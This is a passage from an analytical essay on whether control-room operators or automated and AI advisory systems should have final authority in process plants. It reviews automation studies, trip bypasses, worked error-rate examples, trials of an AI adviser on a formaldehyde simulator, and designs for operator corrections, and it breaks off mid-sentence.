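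The main challenge came from Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list those four alongside two experiments in full-scale nuclear power plant simulators. A blank in the table means there was no result to report.

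| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff, outside their own expertise | −0.82 | | 0 |
| Military staff, futuristic task | 0 | | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | | |
| Nuclear, first experiment | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear, second experiment | 0 | | +1 |

These results look nothing like the averages from the meta-analysis. But only two of the six studies report performance after a failure, so the table is weak evidence of how much professionals' performance drops. One of those two is the first nuclear experiment. The table lists its participants as licensed operators, but according to an earlier slide, most were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

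The second nuclear experiment appears to be the one in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with four degrees of automation. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, and neither their workload nor their performance after a failure changed as expected under the lumberjack effect.

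Wickens and colleagues had five objections:

- The failure was a plant valve that did not close, while the software supporting the crew went on working. A fair test needs the software itself to fail.
- The awareness measure asked operators which plant variables were important, not what their values were.
- The operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
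- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the awareness measure in their slides, arguing that it responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), they answered all five objections and kept their conclusion. They also suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is trivially small.

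The objection about the valve seems decisive for the question of authority. Software that keeps working during a plant fault helps the operator, but the question of who should have the last word arises when the software may be wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning's own 2018 table classifies the performance result from what seems to be the same experiment as routine performance, which rather supports the objection. But they are right that experiments on students can't show what happens to licensed crews, and Wickens and colleagues accept that this remains open. A newer study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), agrees with the meta-analysis. When automation missed a conflict in simulated air traffic control, people with less automation resolved it faster.

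*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes David Kaber and Mica Endsley's proposal that people and software share the monitoring and planning, while a person makes the final decision. Kaber and Endsley found that performance was best at low to intermediate levels of automation. The meta-analysis found no such optimum, because each increase in automation brought both more benefit and more risk. It still recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over.

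The first two premises probably hold if operators have recent practice, their own source of information and enough time. Without these, giving operators the last word is risky.

### Being answerable for the result

Accountability is a different kind of reason for giving operators the last word, because it does not depend on how often they are right. Wen's objection that AI has no value judgement is of this kind, and a level controller cannot weigh a lost day of production against an injured colleague.

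However, the engineers who set a trip limit can also weigh such things, usually with more time than an operator has during an upset, and they are accountable too. Accountability requires a person to answer for each decision, but that person need not be the operator at the board. Legal duties of human oversight may narrow the choice, but they don't make an operator better at detecting a false reading.

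Giving operators the final say can also be unfair to them. If they lack the means to use it well, the arrangement only determines who gets the blame. Bainbridge calls passive monitoring one of the worst kinds of job because it is very boring but very responsible, and gives operators no chance to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility demands.

### When there is no time to ask

Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studies how people and machines share control, has argued since the 1990s that people should not always have final authority. One of his main examples is an engine failure during take-off. Above a certain speed, the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway and has to take off on its remaining power. If an engine fails just before the aircraft reaches that speed, the pilot has a second or two to notice the failure, understand it and decide whether to stop. If the system needs the pilot's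 permission to brake, that permission may come too late.

Inagaki used probability models to compare fixed rules for who has the final say with rules that depend on the situation, and concluded that the machine should sometimes act without the pilot's approval. This holds even if the machine's decisions are no better than the pilot's, because a pilot who needs ten seconds to choose correctly will be too late if there are only two.

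Bainbridge had reached a similar view of process plants. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the company should not build the plant. For slightly slower failures, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. If there are too many actions for one person, the automation can perform some of them.

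The weak point of the argument is that the machine must be right in exactly the unusual conditions where people have no time to check it. The argument also applies to few plant upsets, because most give operators minutes or hours to respond. But there can be reason to take a decision away from people even when they have time. The Enbridge staff had all night, yet they broke a ten-minute limit that an automatic stop would have enforced.

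### Trips and bypasses

Plants already divide authority between people and devices. Jamieson and Skraaning list the kinds of automatic device in one nuclear simulator. Besides controllers, it has programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence. Limitations keep the plant within its operating values, and protections keep it within values critical for safety. Interlocks prevent people from taking certain actions when these would be dangerous.

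An operator can normally put a controller in manual, but a safety instrumented system trips without operator approval. Its designers decided in advance that, at the trip limit, an unnecessary shutdown is better than a delay while people debate whether to shut down.

People can still have the last word by bypassing the trip, which means temporarily disabling it. They often have good reasons. A technician can't test a sensor if every test shuts down the plant, and a low-flow trip would prevent a pump from ever starting. But whoever sets the bypass overrules the trip in advance, without knowing what the readings will be when the danger appears.

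Bypasses also quickly use up the reliability that the company paid for. Suppose a trip fails on one demand in 100, and spends four days a year in bypass. It is then unavailable 1.1% of the time, and the chance that it fails when the plant needs it is

$$1 - 0.99 \times \frac{361}{365} \approx 0.021$$

or about one in 48. Four days have roughly doubled the risk, and this assumes that dangerous upsets are equally likely on any day. In reality, people often use bypasses during start-up, and Yokogawa's *In a Crisis, Are Machines Better Than Humans?* describes start-ups and shutdowns as times of extra stress for operators, who know that things could go wrong. The chemical plant operator who overrode the interlocks because of a level reading, and whose reactor then exploded, shows why a bypass needs a second person's approval and a time limit.

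### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose an operator and a diagnostic system each answer the same yes/no question, such as whether a vessel is too full to keep running. The system is wrong 2% of the time and the operator 5%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 decisions, the system alone is right in 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 49, and the operator alone is right in 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 19. They disagree 68 times, and the system is right in

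$$\frac{49}{49 + 19} \approx 72\%$$

of these cases. The system makes less than half as many errors as the operator, yet it is wrong in more than a quarter of their disagreements.

That does not settle whom to follow, because the two mistakes may have different costs. Always siding with the system in a disagreement leads to 19 mistakes, and always siding with the operator leads to 49. Let $C_S$ be the cost of wrongly following the system and $C_O$ the cost of wrongly following the operator. Siding with the operator is better if

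$$19\,C_S > 49\,C_O, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \frac{C_S}{C_O} > 2.6$$

Suppose a missed overflow costs ten times as much as an unnecessary shutdown, and the vessel is too full in half of the cases. When only the operator or only the system calls for a shutdown, wrongly ignoring that call costs ten times as much as wrongly following it. The best rule is then to follow whichever one calls for the shutdown.

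Danger is usually much rarer than that, which changes the answer. Suppose the vessel is too full in only one case in 1,000, and the error rates are the same in dangerous and safe cases. In a million decisions, the system will detect 49 real dangers that the operator misses and raise 18,981 false alarms that the operator correctly rejects. When the system warns of danger and the operator disagrees, the warning is therefore right only 0.26% of the time, although the system is right in 72% of all disagreements. Stopping on such a warning is worthwhile only if a missed danger does more than about 390 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. This could well be true of an explosion, but hardly of an off-specification batch.

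Now suppose the operator and the system rely on the same sensor, which misleads both in 15 of the 1,000 decisions. Their remaining errors are independent, and their total error rates stay at 2% and 5%.

| Out of 1,000 decisions | Separate evidence | One shared sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 931 | 945 |
| Only the system right | 49 | 35 |
| Only the operator right | 19 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 15 |

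With a shared sensor, the operator and the system disagree only 40 times, and the system is right in 88% of those cases. The cost ratio at which siding with the operator becomes the better choice rises from 2.6 to about 7. A manager who looked only at the disagreements might conclude that conflict had fallen and that the operator should interfere less.

But no rule about the last word can affect cases of false agreement, because the operator and the system do not disagree. Even if every disagreement were resolved correctly, 15 mistakes in 1,000 would remain with a shared sensor, compared with one when the evidence is separate. Giving the operator a separate sensor would therefore do far more good than giving them more authority.

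### A formula or a referee

In *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, Wen and Khan (2024) reinterpret the ways people usually resolve conflicts with each other so that they apply to AI. They then use a mathematical model to quantify the risk of a conflict and identify the strategies that minimise it. They apply the model to a two-phase separator like the one in Wen's earlier simulations.

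Choosing the response with the lowest risk makes sense if "risk" means the risk of an accident. In Wen's earlier formulas, however, "risk" was essentially the size of the gap between the operator and the system, so minimising it only brings the two into agreement, regardless of which was right.

Some human ways of resolving conflict, such as compromise, do not suit physical quantities. Two colleagues who want to spend $60,000 and $45,000 on a repair can agree on a figure in between. But if the transmitter reads 60% and the sight glass reads 45%, the midpoint of 52.5% is wrong whichever instrument is right.

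Wen's thesis contains a more practical list of ways to resolve a conflict, such as restoring a power supply, correcting the wiring, recalibrating a sensor or flushing out dirt. The list also includes faults that clear up by themselves for unknown reasons. The other entries are all ways to find and repair what is wrong, and none requires deciding whether the operator or the system has the last word.

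Wen has also suggested submitting the conflict to a human third party. *Intelligent Techniques for Resolving Conflicts of Knowledge in Multi-Agent Decision Support Systems* (2014) distinguishes arbitration, in which the parties have to accept the third party's decision, from mediation, in which they do not. A simple controller cannot evaluate a mediator's suggestion, so in most plants the third party would have to be an arbitrator.

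In the example above, an arbitrator who is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other two, would reduce mistakes from the system's 20 in 1,000 to about four. With the shared sensor, about 17 would remain. If the arbitrator looks at the same screen as the operator, there may be no improvement.

Enbridge's analyst was close to being such an arbitrator, but relied on the same software that had raised the disputed alarm. Wen also wants the third party to decide promptly, which would be hard for someone who first has to find out what the plant is doing. In many cases a field operator with a radio would be more useful, because they can provide new evidence.

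### Fixed authority, shifting authority and the safe state

A fixed rule that the operator decides makes it clear to everybody who is in charge. It can also leave the operator more options than obeying or ignoring the software. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what an air traffic controller can do with a recommendation: accept it, override it, modify it, ask others to verify it, disable part of the system for a while, or refer the problem to technical support. The same choices would suit a board operator who has time to use them. But checking takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

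By Inagaki's reasoning, who has authority should depend on time pressure. In the example with separate evidence, suppose the operator's error rate rises from 5% to 30% when there are only 30 seconds to decide, while the system's stays at 2%. The system is then right in 95% of disagreements, and siding with the operator is better only if wrongly following the system would do at least 21 times as much harm as wrongly following the operator. Favouring the operator can therefore be a bad rule in an emergency, even if it is a good one when there is plenty of time.

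Handing authority to the system is difficult because operators have to know which decisions it has taken over, or the shift becomes another source of mode confusion. They may also resist the shift. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A system that took control under heavy load would therefore do so when operators were most inclined to override it. A fixed trip limit avoids some of the mode confusion because operators can learn it in advance.

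The third possibility is to put the plant into a safe state whenever the operator and the system seriously disagree. Nobody then has to decide who is right, which makes this the best rule when shutting down is simple and cheap. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown in such cases, but notes that some processes have to be stabilised instead, as an aircraft in flight does.

Shutting down a process plant can also be dangerous. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically near the start of the accident, but its fuel kept producing heat and still needed cooling water. In some chemical reactors, stopping the stirrer or the coolant can let the reaction run out of control. Shutting down one unit can also push the problem into the next, as happened with the naphtha at Toledo. A plant that stops also has to start again, and the crew at Texas City were doing that when the tower overflowed.

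Even the simple separator's outlet valve has no position that is always safe, because closing it is dangerous if the level is rising and leaving it open is dangerous if the level is falling. Closing both the inlet and the outlet would protect against either danger, provided that the wells and pipes upstream can withstand the resulting pressure.

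## What trials of AI decision support in control rooms have found

Whether operators should make the final decision depends partly on how well they use advice. Companies now sell AI advisory systems to process plants, but they mostly publish results about energy and money. Evidence about operators comes from trials, many of which tested students on a simulator.

### What companies were installing in 2026

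Honeywell introduced Experion Cognition in June 2026 with a live demonstration at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the platform makes recommendations, and its AI agents also deal with abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. Honeywell expects it to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run a plant with a veteran's knowledge. Borouge describes the gains in efficiency and reliability as potential. If Bainbridge was right about how operators lose their skills, an inexperienced operator with more equipment to watch is also the least likely to notice an agent's mistake.

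ControlRooms, a company in Texas, launched four AI agents in September 2026. The agents give advice, and the launch announcement describes no control actions. One agent learns how thousands of measurements normally move together and flags departures before the ordinary alarms sound. Another suggests remedies, a third records operators' observations, and the last writes summaries for the next shift. The company claims in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* that the product runs at more than 30 plants and adds tens of millions of dollars to profits. One customer projects $25 million in extra earnings by 2030. These figures don't measure whether operators diagnose upsets any better.

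The most solid numbers come from COMPAS, which Evonik Oxeno uses in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating states of a plant and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. The software recommends efficient settings on a dashboard, for example for separating 1-butene from very similar molecules, and the operator decides whether to use them. Evonik reports that in the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8%. It hopes for long-term savings of 9 to 18%.

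The first two figures are the company's own measurements, and they describe the plant rather than its operators. Saving steam also tests an operator's judgement less than handling an upset does, since a poor recommendation would probably waste some energy or produce an off-specification batch.

### An adviser for a formaldehyde plant

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of people in a trial of an AI adviser built for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. One part of the adviser finds the fault and chooses a procedure, and another suggests the exact value to enter.

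The part that finds the fault is an influence diagram, a network linking possible faults, measurements, actions and the value of each outcome. Engineers build it from expert knowledge, including the physical equations of the equipment. From the current readings, the diagram calculates how probable each fault is. It then works out the expected utility of each action:

$$EU(a_i) = \sum_j U(a_i, h_j)\,P(h_j \mid \varepsilon)$$

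Here $P(h_j \mid \varepsilon)$ is the probability of fault $h_j$ given the readings $\varepsilon$, and $U(a_i, h_j)$ is how good action $a_i$ would be if $h_j$ were the actual fault. The diagram recommends the action with the highest total.

Suppose the pressure in the methanol tank is falling, and the diagram gives an 80% probability that the pressure controller has failed and a 20% probability that the nitrogen supply has. Adjusting the nitrogen valve by hand is worth 100 points if the controller has failed and 0 if the nitrogen supply has. Switching to the backup supply is worth 60 and 90 points respectively. Weighted by probability, adjusting by hand scores 80 and switching scores 66, so the adviser recommends adjusting by hand. If new readings make the two faults equally likely, the scores become 50 and 75, and the adviser recommends switching.

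The trial used a dynamic version, which repeats the network for a series of time steps and links each step to the one before. This allows it to make short-term predictions and identify a likely cause before the alarm sounds.

The diagram works with ranges, so it might recommend a nitrogen flow somewhere between two values. A learned controller supplies the exact figure. It is a neural network that learned by trial and error on the simulator, with a reward at each step of

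$$r = -\sum_i |y_i - y_{i,sp}|$$

where $y_i$ is a measurement and $y_{i,sp}$ its setpoint. The further the process is from its targets, the lower the reward. There is a separate learned controller for each kind of fault, and the diagram's diagnosis determines which one runs.

A neural network's reasoning is hard to inspect, so the designers added a check. The operator sees the exact value the network suggests only if it falls within the diagram's range, and otherwise sees just the range. This should catch a wild suggestion, but it would not reliably catch a false measurement, because the network and the diagram use the same process data and could be wrong together.

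### Three faults and two groups

The participants were chemical engineering students who rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average. Both groups had an alarm list and written procedures on the screen. The AI group also had a box showing the likely cause, a shortened procedure and the suggested value, with a button that blinked when the advice changed. The students had to carry out the advice themselves.

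Each student faced three faults, in scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

- **Pressure control fails on the methanol tank.** The operator has to adjust the nitrogen by hand. If the pressure drops too far, air can enter the tank and form a flammable mixture.
- **The main nitrogen supply fails.** The operator has to switch to a backup that starts slowly, and reduce the pump's power in the meantime so that the pressure falls less quickly.
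- **Temperature control fails in the heat recovery section.** Adjusting the cooling water by hand doesn't work, so a field operator has to make the repair. Until then, the control room operator must keep the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms.

The researchers recorded simulator logs, eye movements, heart rate and questionnaire answers. Students with AI support reacted and recovered faster, followed the written procedures more accurately, had fewer alarms and reported a lower task load. The consequences for the plant, which ranged from a safe state to a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were about the same in both groups.

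The preprint *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports lower overall performance with AI in its results section but better performance in its discussion. The results section of the journal version also reports higher performance.

The journal version is probably right, because a group that recovers faster should also score higher on "overall performance". For the two tank faults, *Managing the unexpected*, which comes from the same experiment, defines the fastest quarter of recoveries as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and the rest as "poor". Since "overall performance" largely measures speed, it adds little to the finding that people with AI support were quicker.

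The benefit shrank when the reactor fault brought a flood of alarms. The AI group followed the procedures less accurately than in the easier scenarios and reported a higher load. The advice itself may be part of the reason, because the learned controller kept raising and lowering its suggested value in a wave to hold the reactor temperature. A machine can follow such a pattern, but a student who has to read each value, decide and enter it by hand will always be late. Abbas and colleagues accept that the learned controller needs to account for human delay.

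### Did awareness rise or fall?

In the abstract and conclusion of both versions, Abbas and colleagues report that the adviser increased situation awareness. But in the group comparison they report lower scores with AI on both awareness measures, SART and SPAM, and in the discussion they also describe awareness as lower. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) describe the same experiment in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*. They found better performance and less mental load but, in line with the lower scores, warn that awareness may decrease as operators come to depend on the advice.

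The lower SART score is hard to interpret because of the formula in the paper. Abbas and colleagues print it as

$$\text{SART Understanding} = \text{SART Demand} - \text{SART Supply}$$

which leaves out the understanding ratings in the standard formula, $U - (D - S)$, and reverses the sign of the rest. If the adviser makes the task less demanding and lowers $D$ by 3 points, the standard score rises by 3 but the printed one falls by 3. If the researchers really used the printed formula, a lower score could mean better awareness.

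There is some evidence that the scores were not calculated with the printed formula. In *Managing the unexpected*, participants with higher SART scores failed less often, as one would expect from the standard formula. Under the printed formula, a high score means that the task demanded a lot of attention compared with what the person had to give, so high scorers should have failed more often. A misprint therefore seems more likely than a wrong calculation, and the lower score probably does mean that students felt less aware. Only recalculating the score from the published data would settle this.

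The SPAM comparison has a different problem, because the two groups did not take quite the same test. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, explain that observers questioned many participants at around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. The AI group got its first question as early as the 2nd minute, because the advice came before the alarms, and some of that group's questions were about the AI. The trial gives no good reason to believe that awareness improved, and only weak evidence that it fell.

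### A missing student and a one-sided measure of error

The paper gives a total of 47 participants, but its groups of 23 and 25 add up to 48. An error of one student would hardly change an average, but it matters more for counts of rare events, because one person is 4% of a group of 25. It is also unclear whether a student was counted twice or placed in the wrong group, so small differences in how many students failed deserve little weight.

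A more serious difficulty is that the researchers counted disagreement with the learned controller as error. For the AI group, they measured error as the difference between each student's setting and the controller's suggestion. They justified this by assuming that the suggestion was optimal in this experiment, and they noted that larger deviations went with worse consequences.

That assumption is reasonable for these faults, since the learned controller restored the simulated process when it acted alone. But it means the trial measured how well people follow good advice. A student who rightly rejected a bad suggestion would have scored as badly as one who ignored a good one. The correlation with bad consequences doesn't show that departing from the advice caused them, because a student who is already losing control of the plant may depart from the advice for that reason.

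The accuracy measure used for both groups has a milder form of the same problem. It compares the student's setting with a fixed value from the written procedure, but the learned controller adapts its value to the state of the plant, so a student who follows the AI closely could score as less accurate.

### The same experiment with four groups

Abbas and colleagues compared two of the four groups in a larger experiment. *Managing the unexpected* covers all four groups, with 92 participants, 87 of whom were included in the analysis. The first group had paper procedures and unsorted alarms. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth had everything the third had, plus the AI adviser.

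The last two groups differed only in the adviser, so comparing them is the fairest test of the AI. For both tank faults, the AI group reacted and recovered much faster and had fewer alarms. When the nitrogen supply failed, it also had less serious consequences. During the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. The comparison involved 34 statistical tests, so one or two would probably be significant by chance even if the adviser had no effect. Chance could explain the difference in acknowledged alarms, but not the large gains in speed.

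The share of participants who failed did not differ significantly between these two groups in any scenario. With the easiest fault, there was almost no room for improvement because nearly everyone succeeded. The researchers also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success with the harder faults:

| Support | Nitrogen supply fails, Bayesian network | Alarm flood, Bayesian network | Alarm flood, regression |
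|---|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, unsorted alarms | 69% | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, prioritised alarms | 87% | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritised alarms | 86% | 36% | 43% |
| The same with AI adviser | 91% | 31% | 45% |

For the alarm flood, the AI group ranks third in one model and first in the other. The regression is less reliable here because it treats the group number, from 1 to 4, as a quantity with a single coefficient, so its estimates tend to rise or fall steadily from the first group to the last. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction, but the last two groups had only 21 people each, so the gap between 36% and 31% is about one person. These results don't show whether the AI helped or made the alarm flood worse.

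The evidence for prioritising the alarms is stronger. The second group failed significantly less often than the first during the alarm flood, although this result also comes from one of many tests.

The most useful findings on conflict come from watching the students. Amazu and colleagues saw many members of the AI group rely on the on-screen procedures instead of the AI. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a full procedure. Others tried to follow both and thought the two contradicted each other, although the AI's steps were mostly a shortened version of the procedure. Their performance suffered, they trusted the AI less, and they stopped using it.

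These students faced an apparent action conflict between two sources of guidance that largely agreed. The conflict only used up time, whereas a disagreement about the plant might have prompted a useful check. The "AI group" also included people who hardly used the AI, which affects how we interpret the trial.

Some failures had little to do with any kind of support. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a display, because both buttons were blue. Some AI users skipped crucial steps, and several did not notice the suggestion at first.

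### Nuclear trials and licensed operators

In earlier nuclear engineering work, Hsieh and colleagues (2012) developed a system that helps operators identify the right procedure for an abnormal event by filtering out irrelevant information, and tested it with 32 graduate students. Abbas and colleagues summarise the results as 25% fewer errors, 25% less decision time and 18% higher accuracy. If the errors and the accuracy are relative changes in the same measure, the students chose wrongly about 42% of the time without the system and still did so about 31% of the time with it.

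Kang and Lee (2022) built a system that monitors the plant in the first minutes of a nuclear emergency and shows the operator only the most relevant tasks. In simulated emergencies, it cut the number of tasks by 95%. A shorter list helps only if it includes the right tasks, and the system follows fixed rules that may not fit an unexpected event. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, neither nuclear study measured situation awareness, so the studies can't show whether operators saved time but understood less of what was happening.

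| Trial | Participants | Result with more support | Deliberately wrong advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde plant, two groups (Abbas and colleagues) | 47 or 48 students | Faster and less loaded, consequences about equal, awareness unclear | No, advice assumed optimal |
| Formaldehyde plant, four groups (*Managing the unexpected*) | 87 analysed, mostly students, 21 with AI | Faster with two faults, no significant change in failures | No |
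| Nuclear procedures (Hsieh and colleagues) | 32 graduate students | 25% fewer errors, 25% less time | Not reported in the summaries |
| Nuclear emergencies (Kang and Lee) | Not given in the summaries | 95% fewer tasks | Not reported in the summaries |
| Automated nuclear procedures (Jamieson and Skraaning) | Licensed crews, eight per condition | Better awareness, no clear change in workload | No, a valve failed but the software kept working |

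The first two rows and the papers by Mietkiewicz and Amazu all describe the same experiment. The four publications reporting faster responses therefore draw on a single group of people at one simulator and are not independent confirmations.

We also know little about working operators, because the only licensed crews in the table used automated procedures, not an AI that diagnoses faults. Experienced operators might gain less than students because they already know what to do, or they might be better at spotting bad advice. Amazu and colleagues' participants included some university staff, but too few to test either possibility.

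*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* shows that such a trial can be run with experts. It describes a test of a recommender for power grid operators in a realistic replica of a utility control room in the United States. The researchers looked for people with substantial expertise in control room procedures. The room has 16 consoles, but Covid restrictions limited the researchers to studying one participant at a time. Testing people individually can show how an expert treats a recommendation, but not how a crew does. At Enbridge, the trouble came from colleagues deferring to one person's interpretation of the software.

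### Assistants that work with language

ControlRooms' product is closer to a language-model assistant, a program that reads and writes ordinary text. Its advising agent draws on engineering documents and operating procedures, and its handover agent drafts written and spoken summaries. None of the trials in the table tested this kind of assistant.

Results from the formaldehyde adviser don't carry over easily to programs that compose their own sentences. The adviser could recommend only actions that engineers had built into its diagram, and a range check covered its numbers. Such a program could suggest a step that appears in no procedure, or leave out one that does, and a check on a single number would not catch either mistake. But an operator could ask the program why it identified the transmitter as a possible fault, which the adviser's suggestion box did not allow.

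Shift handover is a promising use for AI decision support. At Texas City, the one-line logbook entry left for the next operator omitted the fact that the surrounding pipes were full. A program that prompted the night shift for the missing details, or found them in the valve records, could have helped a great deal. One that only polished the entry would have left the same gap and perhaps made the entry more convincing. A trial could test this by giving the outgoing shift an important fact and checking whether the incoming shift knows it an hour later. Profits at 30 plants don't measure whether such facts are passed on.

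### What happens when the advice is wrong

Researchers did not report giving operators deliberately wrong advice in any of the process-plant and nuclear trials above. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because an adviser can be dangerous when its advice is wrong. If the advice is always right, researchers can't tell whether students who follow it quickly are exercising good judgement or following whatever advice appears.

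Researchers have tested AI decision support in other fields, including in the Mars-landing experiments by Srivastava and colleagues. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on whether people accept or change an AI's assessment, including when the AI is wrong. The experiments imitate RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Users of the real system agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its predictions that a prisoner will reoffend are correct.

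These figures do not quite prove automation bias, because they do not show how often staff agreed with wrong assessments. If few prisoners reoffend, most of the system's assessments may be correct "low risk" ones, and agreeing with those is no mistake. A high acceptance rate in a control room is similarly hard to interpret unless acceptance of good and bad advice is measured separately.

Researchers could run such a test on the formaldehyde simulator by making the tank's pressure transmitter read too high, so that the adviser recommends less nitrogen while the real pressure is falling. They could record how many students notice and how long they take. The control group would need the same false reading, because people without AI can be misled by it too.

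### Are the two together better than either alone?

Comparing operators with and without AI support shows whether the AI helps them, but not whether they do better than the software would alone. Patton observed that human-automation teams are often less accurate than the automation alone, which suggests that operators can do better with AI than without it and still make the result worse than if the software had worked alone.

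In the earlier example, the system was wrong in 20 of 1,000 decisions and the operator in 50. Only the system was wrong in 19 cases, and only the operator was wrong in 49. The pair does better than the system alone only if the operator's overrides correct more mistakes than they introduce. If the operator overrules the system in 15 of the 19 cases and also, wrongly, in 10 of the 49, the pair makes 20 − 15 + 10 = 15 mistakes, fewer than either alone. If the wrong overrides rise to 25, the pair makes 30 mistakes, which is fewer than the operator's 50 but more than the system's 20.

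The formaldehyde trial's measure of error could not have shown an operator and the AI together doing better than the AI alone, because the researchers treated the AI's advice as optimal. Every departure from the advice counted against the operator, who could at best match the AI by following it exactly.

The limited evidence favours the software in this setting. Acting alone in the simulator, the learned controller restored both the tank pressure and the reactor temperature. Under both statistical models, the expected success rate for students with AI support during the alarm flood was below half. Students with AI support therefore probably did worse than the learned controller alone. But its designers had trained it for these faults, on the same simulator and with working instruments. Nobody tested it on an unfamiliar fault, the situation in which a plant would most need the operator.

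## Designing advice that operators can question and correct

Operators need a way to correct an AI adviser's advice when they meet a fault its designers did not foresee. A correction can mean refusing one recommendation, marking an input as wrong so that the program recalculates, or changing the model permanently. These corrections differ in who should be able to make them, how quickly, and how much damage a mistake can do.

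### Refusals, input corrections and model changes

Suppose the level reading on the separator is falling, and the adviser recommends closing the outlet valve a little. A board operator who doubts this should be able to refuse in a second without giving a reason, because there may not be time to give one. But refusing changes very little, because the adviser still has the same reading and will probably repeat the recommendation a minute later.

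With an input correction, the operator marks the level transmitter as unreliable and the adviser recalculates without it. This changes every piece of advice that depended on the reading, so a wrong mark can do more harm than a wrong refusal. The chemical plant operator who disbelieved a level reading and overrode the interlocks made this kind of mistake. The mark should therefore show who made it and when, appear on everyone's screen, and expire at the end of the shift unless somebody renews it. It should affect only the adviser, not the alarms or trips.

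A model change affects how the adviser works on every later shift, for example by giving the transmitter less weight or adding a fault to the adviser's list. It needs formal change control, in which engineers review the change, test it, approve it in writing and keep a way to undo it. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026), Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues for applying this control to both models and data sources.

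| Correction | Who may make it | Time needed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Board operator alone | Seconds | One recommendation |
| Input correction | Board operator, with a colleague's confirmation soon afterwards | About a minute | Until it expires or a technician repairs the instrument |
| Model change | Engineers, after review and testing | Days or weeks | Until the next approved change |

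Letting the adviser learn directly from refusals is risky, because a refusal shows only what one person believed at the time. At Enbridge, staff dismissed correct leak alarms as column separation all night, and software that learned from those dismissals would have become less likely to report the next rupture. Texas A&M University's *Artificial + human intelligence merge in the world of process safety systems*, an account of work by Faisal Khan and colleagues, lists human error in feedback among the risks of combining AI with human judgement. Because operators have information that the adviser lacks, engineers can still collect the refusals and look for patterns in them, preferably after checking whether each one was correct.

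### A flow balance on the separator

At Texas City, the control system had the flows into and out of the tower but did not compare them. An adviser on the separator could do this with very little arithmetic. Suppose the vessel has an area of 1 m², and the meters show 0.06 m³ of oil a minute entering and 0.05 leaving. The level should then change at a rate of

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{Q_{in} - Q_{out}}{A} = \frac{0.06 - 0.05}{1} = 0.01 \text{ m/min}$$

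or 1 cm a minute upwards. The transmitter, however, shows it falling by 1 cm a minute. The level controller is in manual, so the valve stays where it is.

| Minutes | Transmitter | Level from the flow balance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 cm | 50 cm | 0 cm |
| 2.5 | 47.5 cm | 52.5 cm | 5 cm |
| 5 | 45 cm | 55 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 | 40 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm |

Flow meters are not exact either. If each can be wrong by 2%, the balance can be off by up to 0.22 cm a minute. That is about 2 cm over ten minutes, but more than 3 m over a day, which is over three times the height of the 1 m vessel. The adviser should therefore compare how much the two levels have changed over the last ten minutes instead of running one balance indefinitely. With a limit of 5 cm, the warning would appear after two and a half minutes.

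With this limit, a transmitter drifting by less than half a centimetre a minute never sets off the warning, although it could be 20 cm wrong within an hour. Operators would still need to check the sight glass routinely. On a real separator, the oil also arrives mixed with gas, which makes the inflow harder to measure, so the limit would probably need to be wider.

After ten minutes, if the trips are at 15 and 85 cm, the screen could show:

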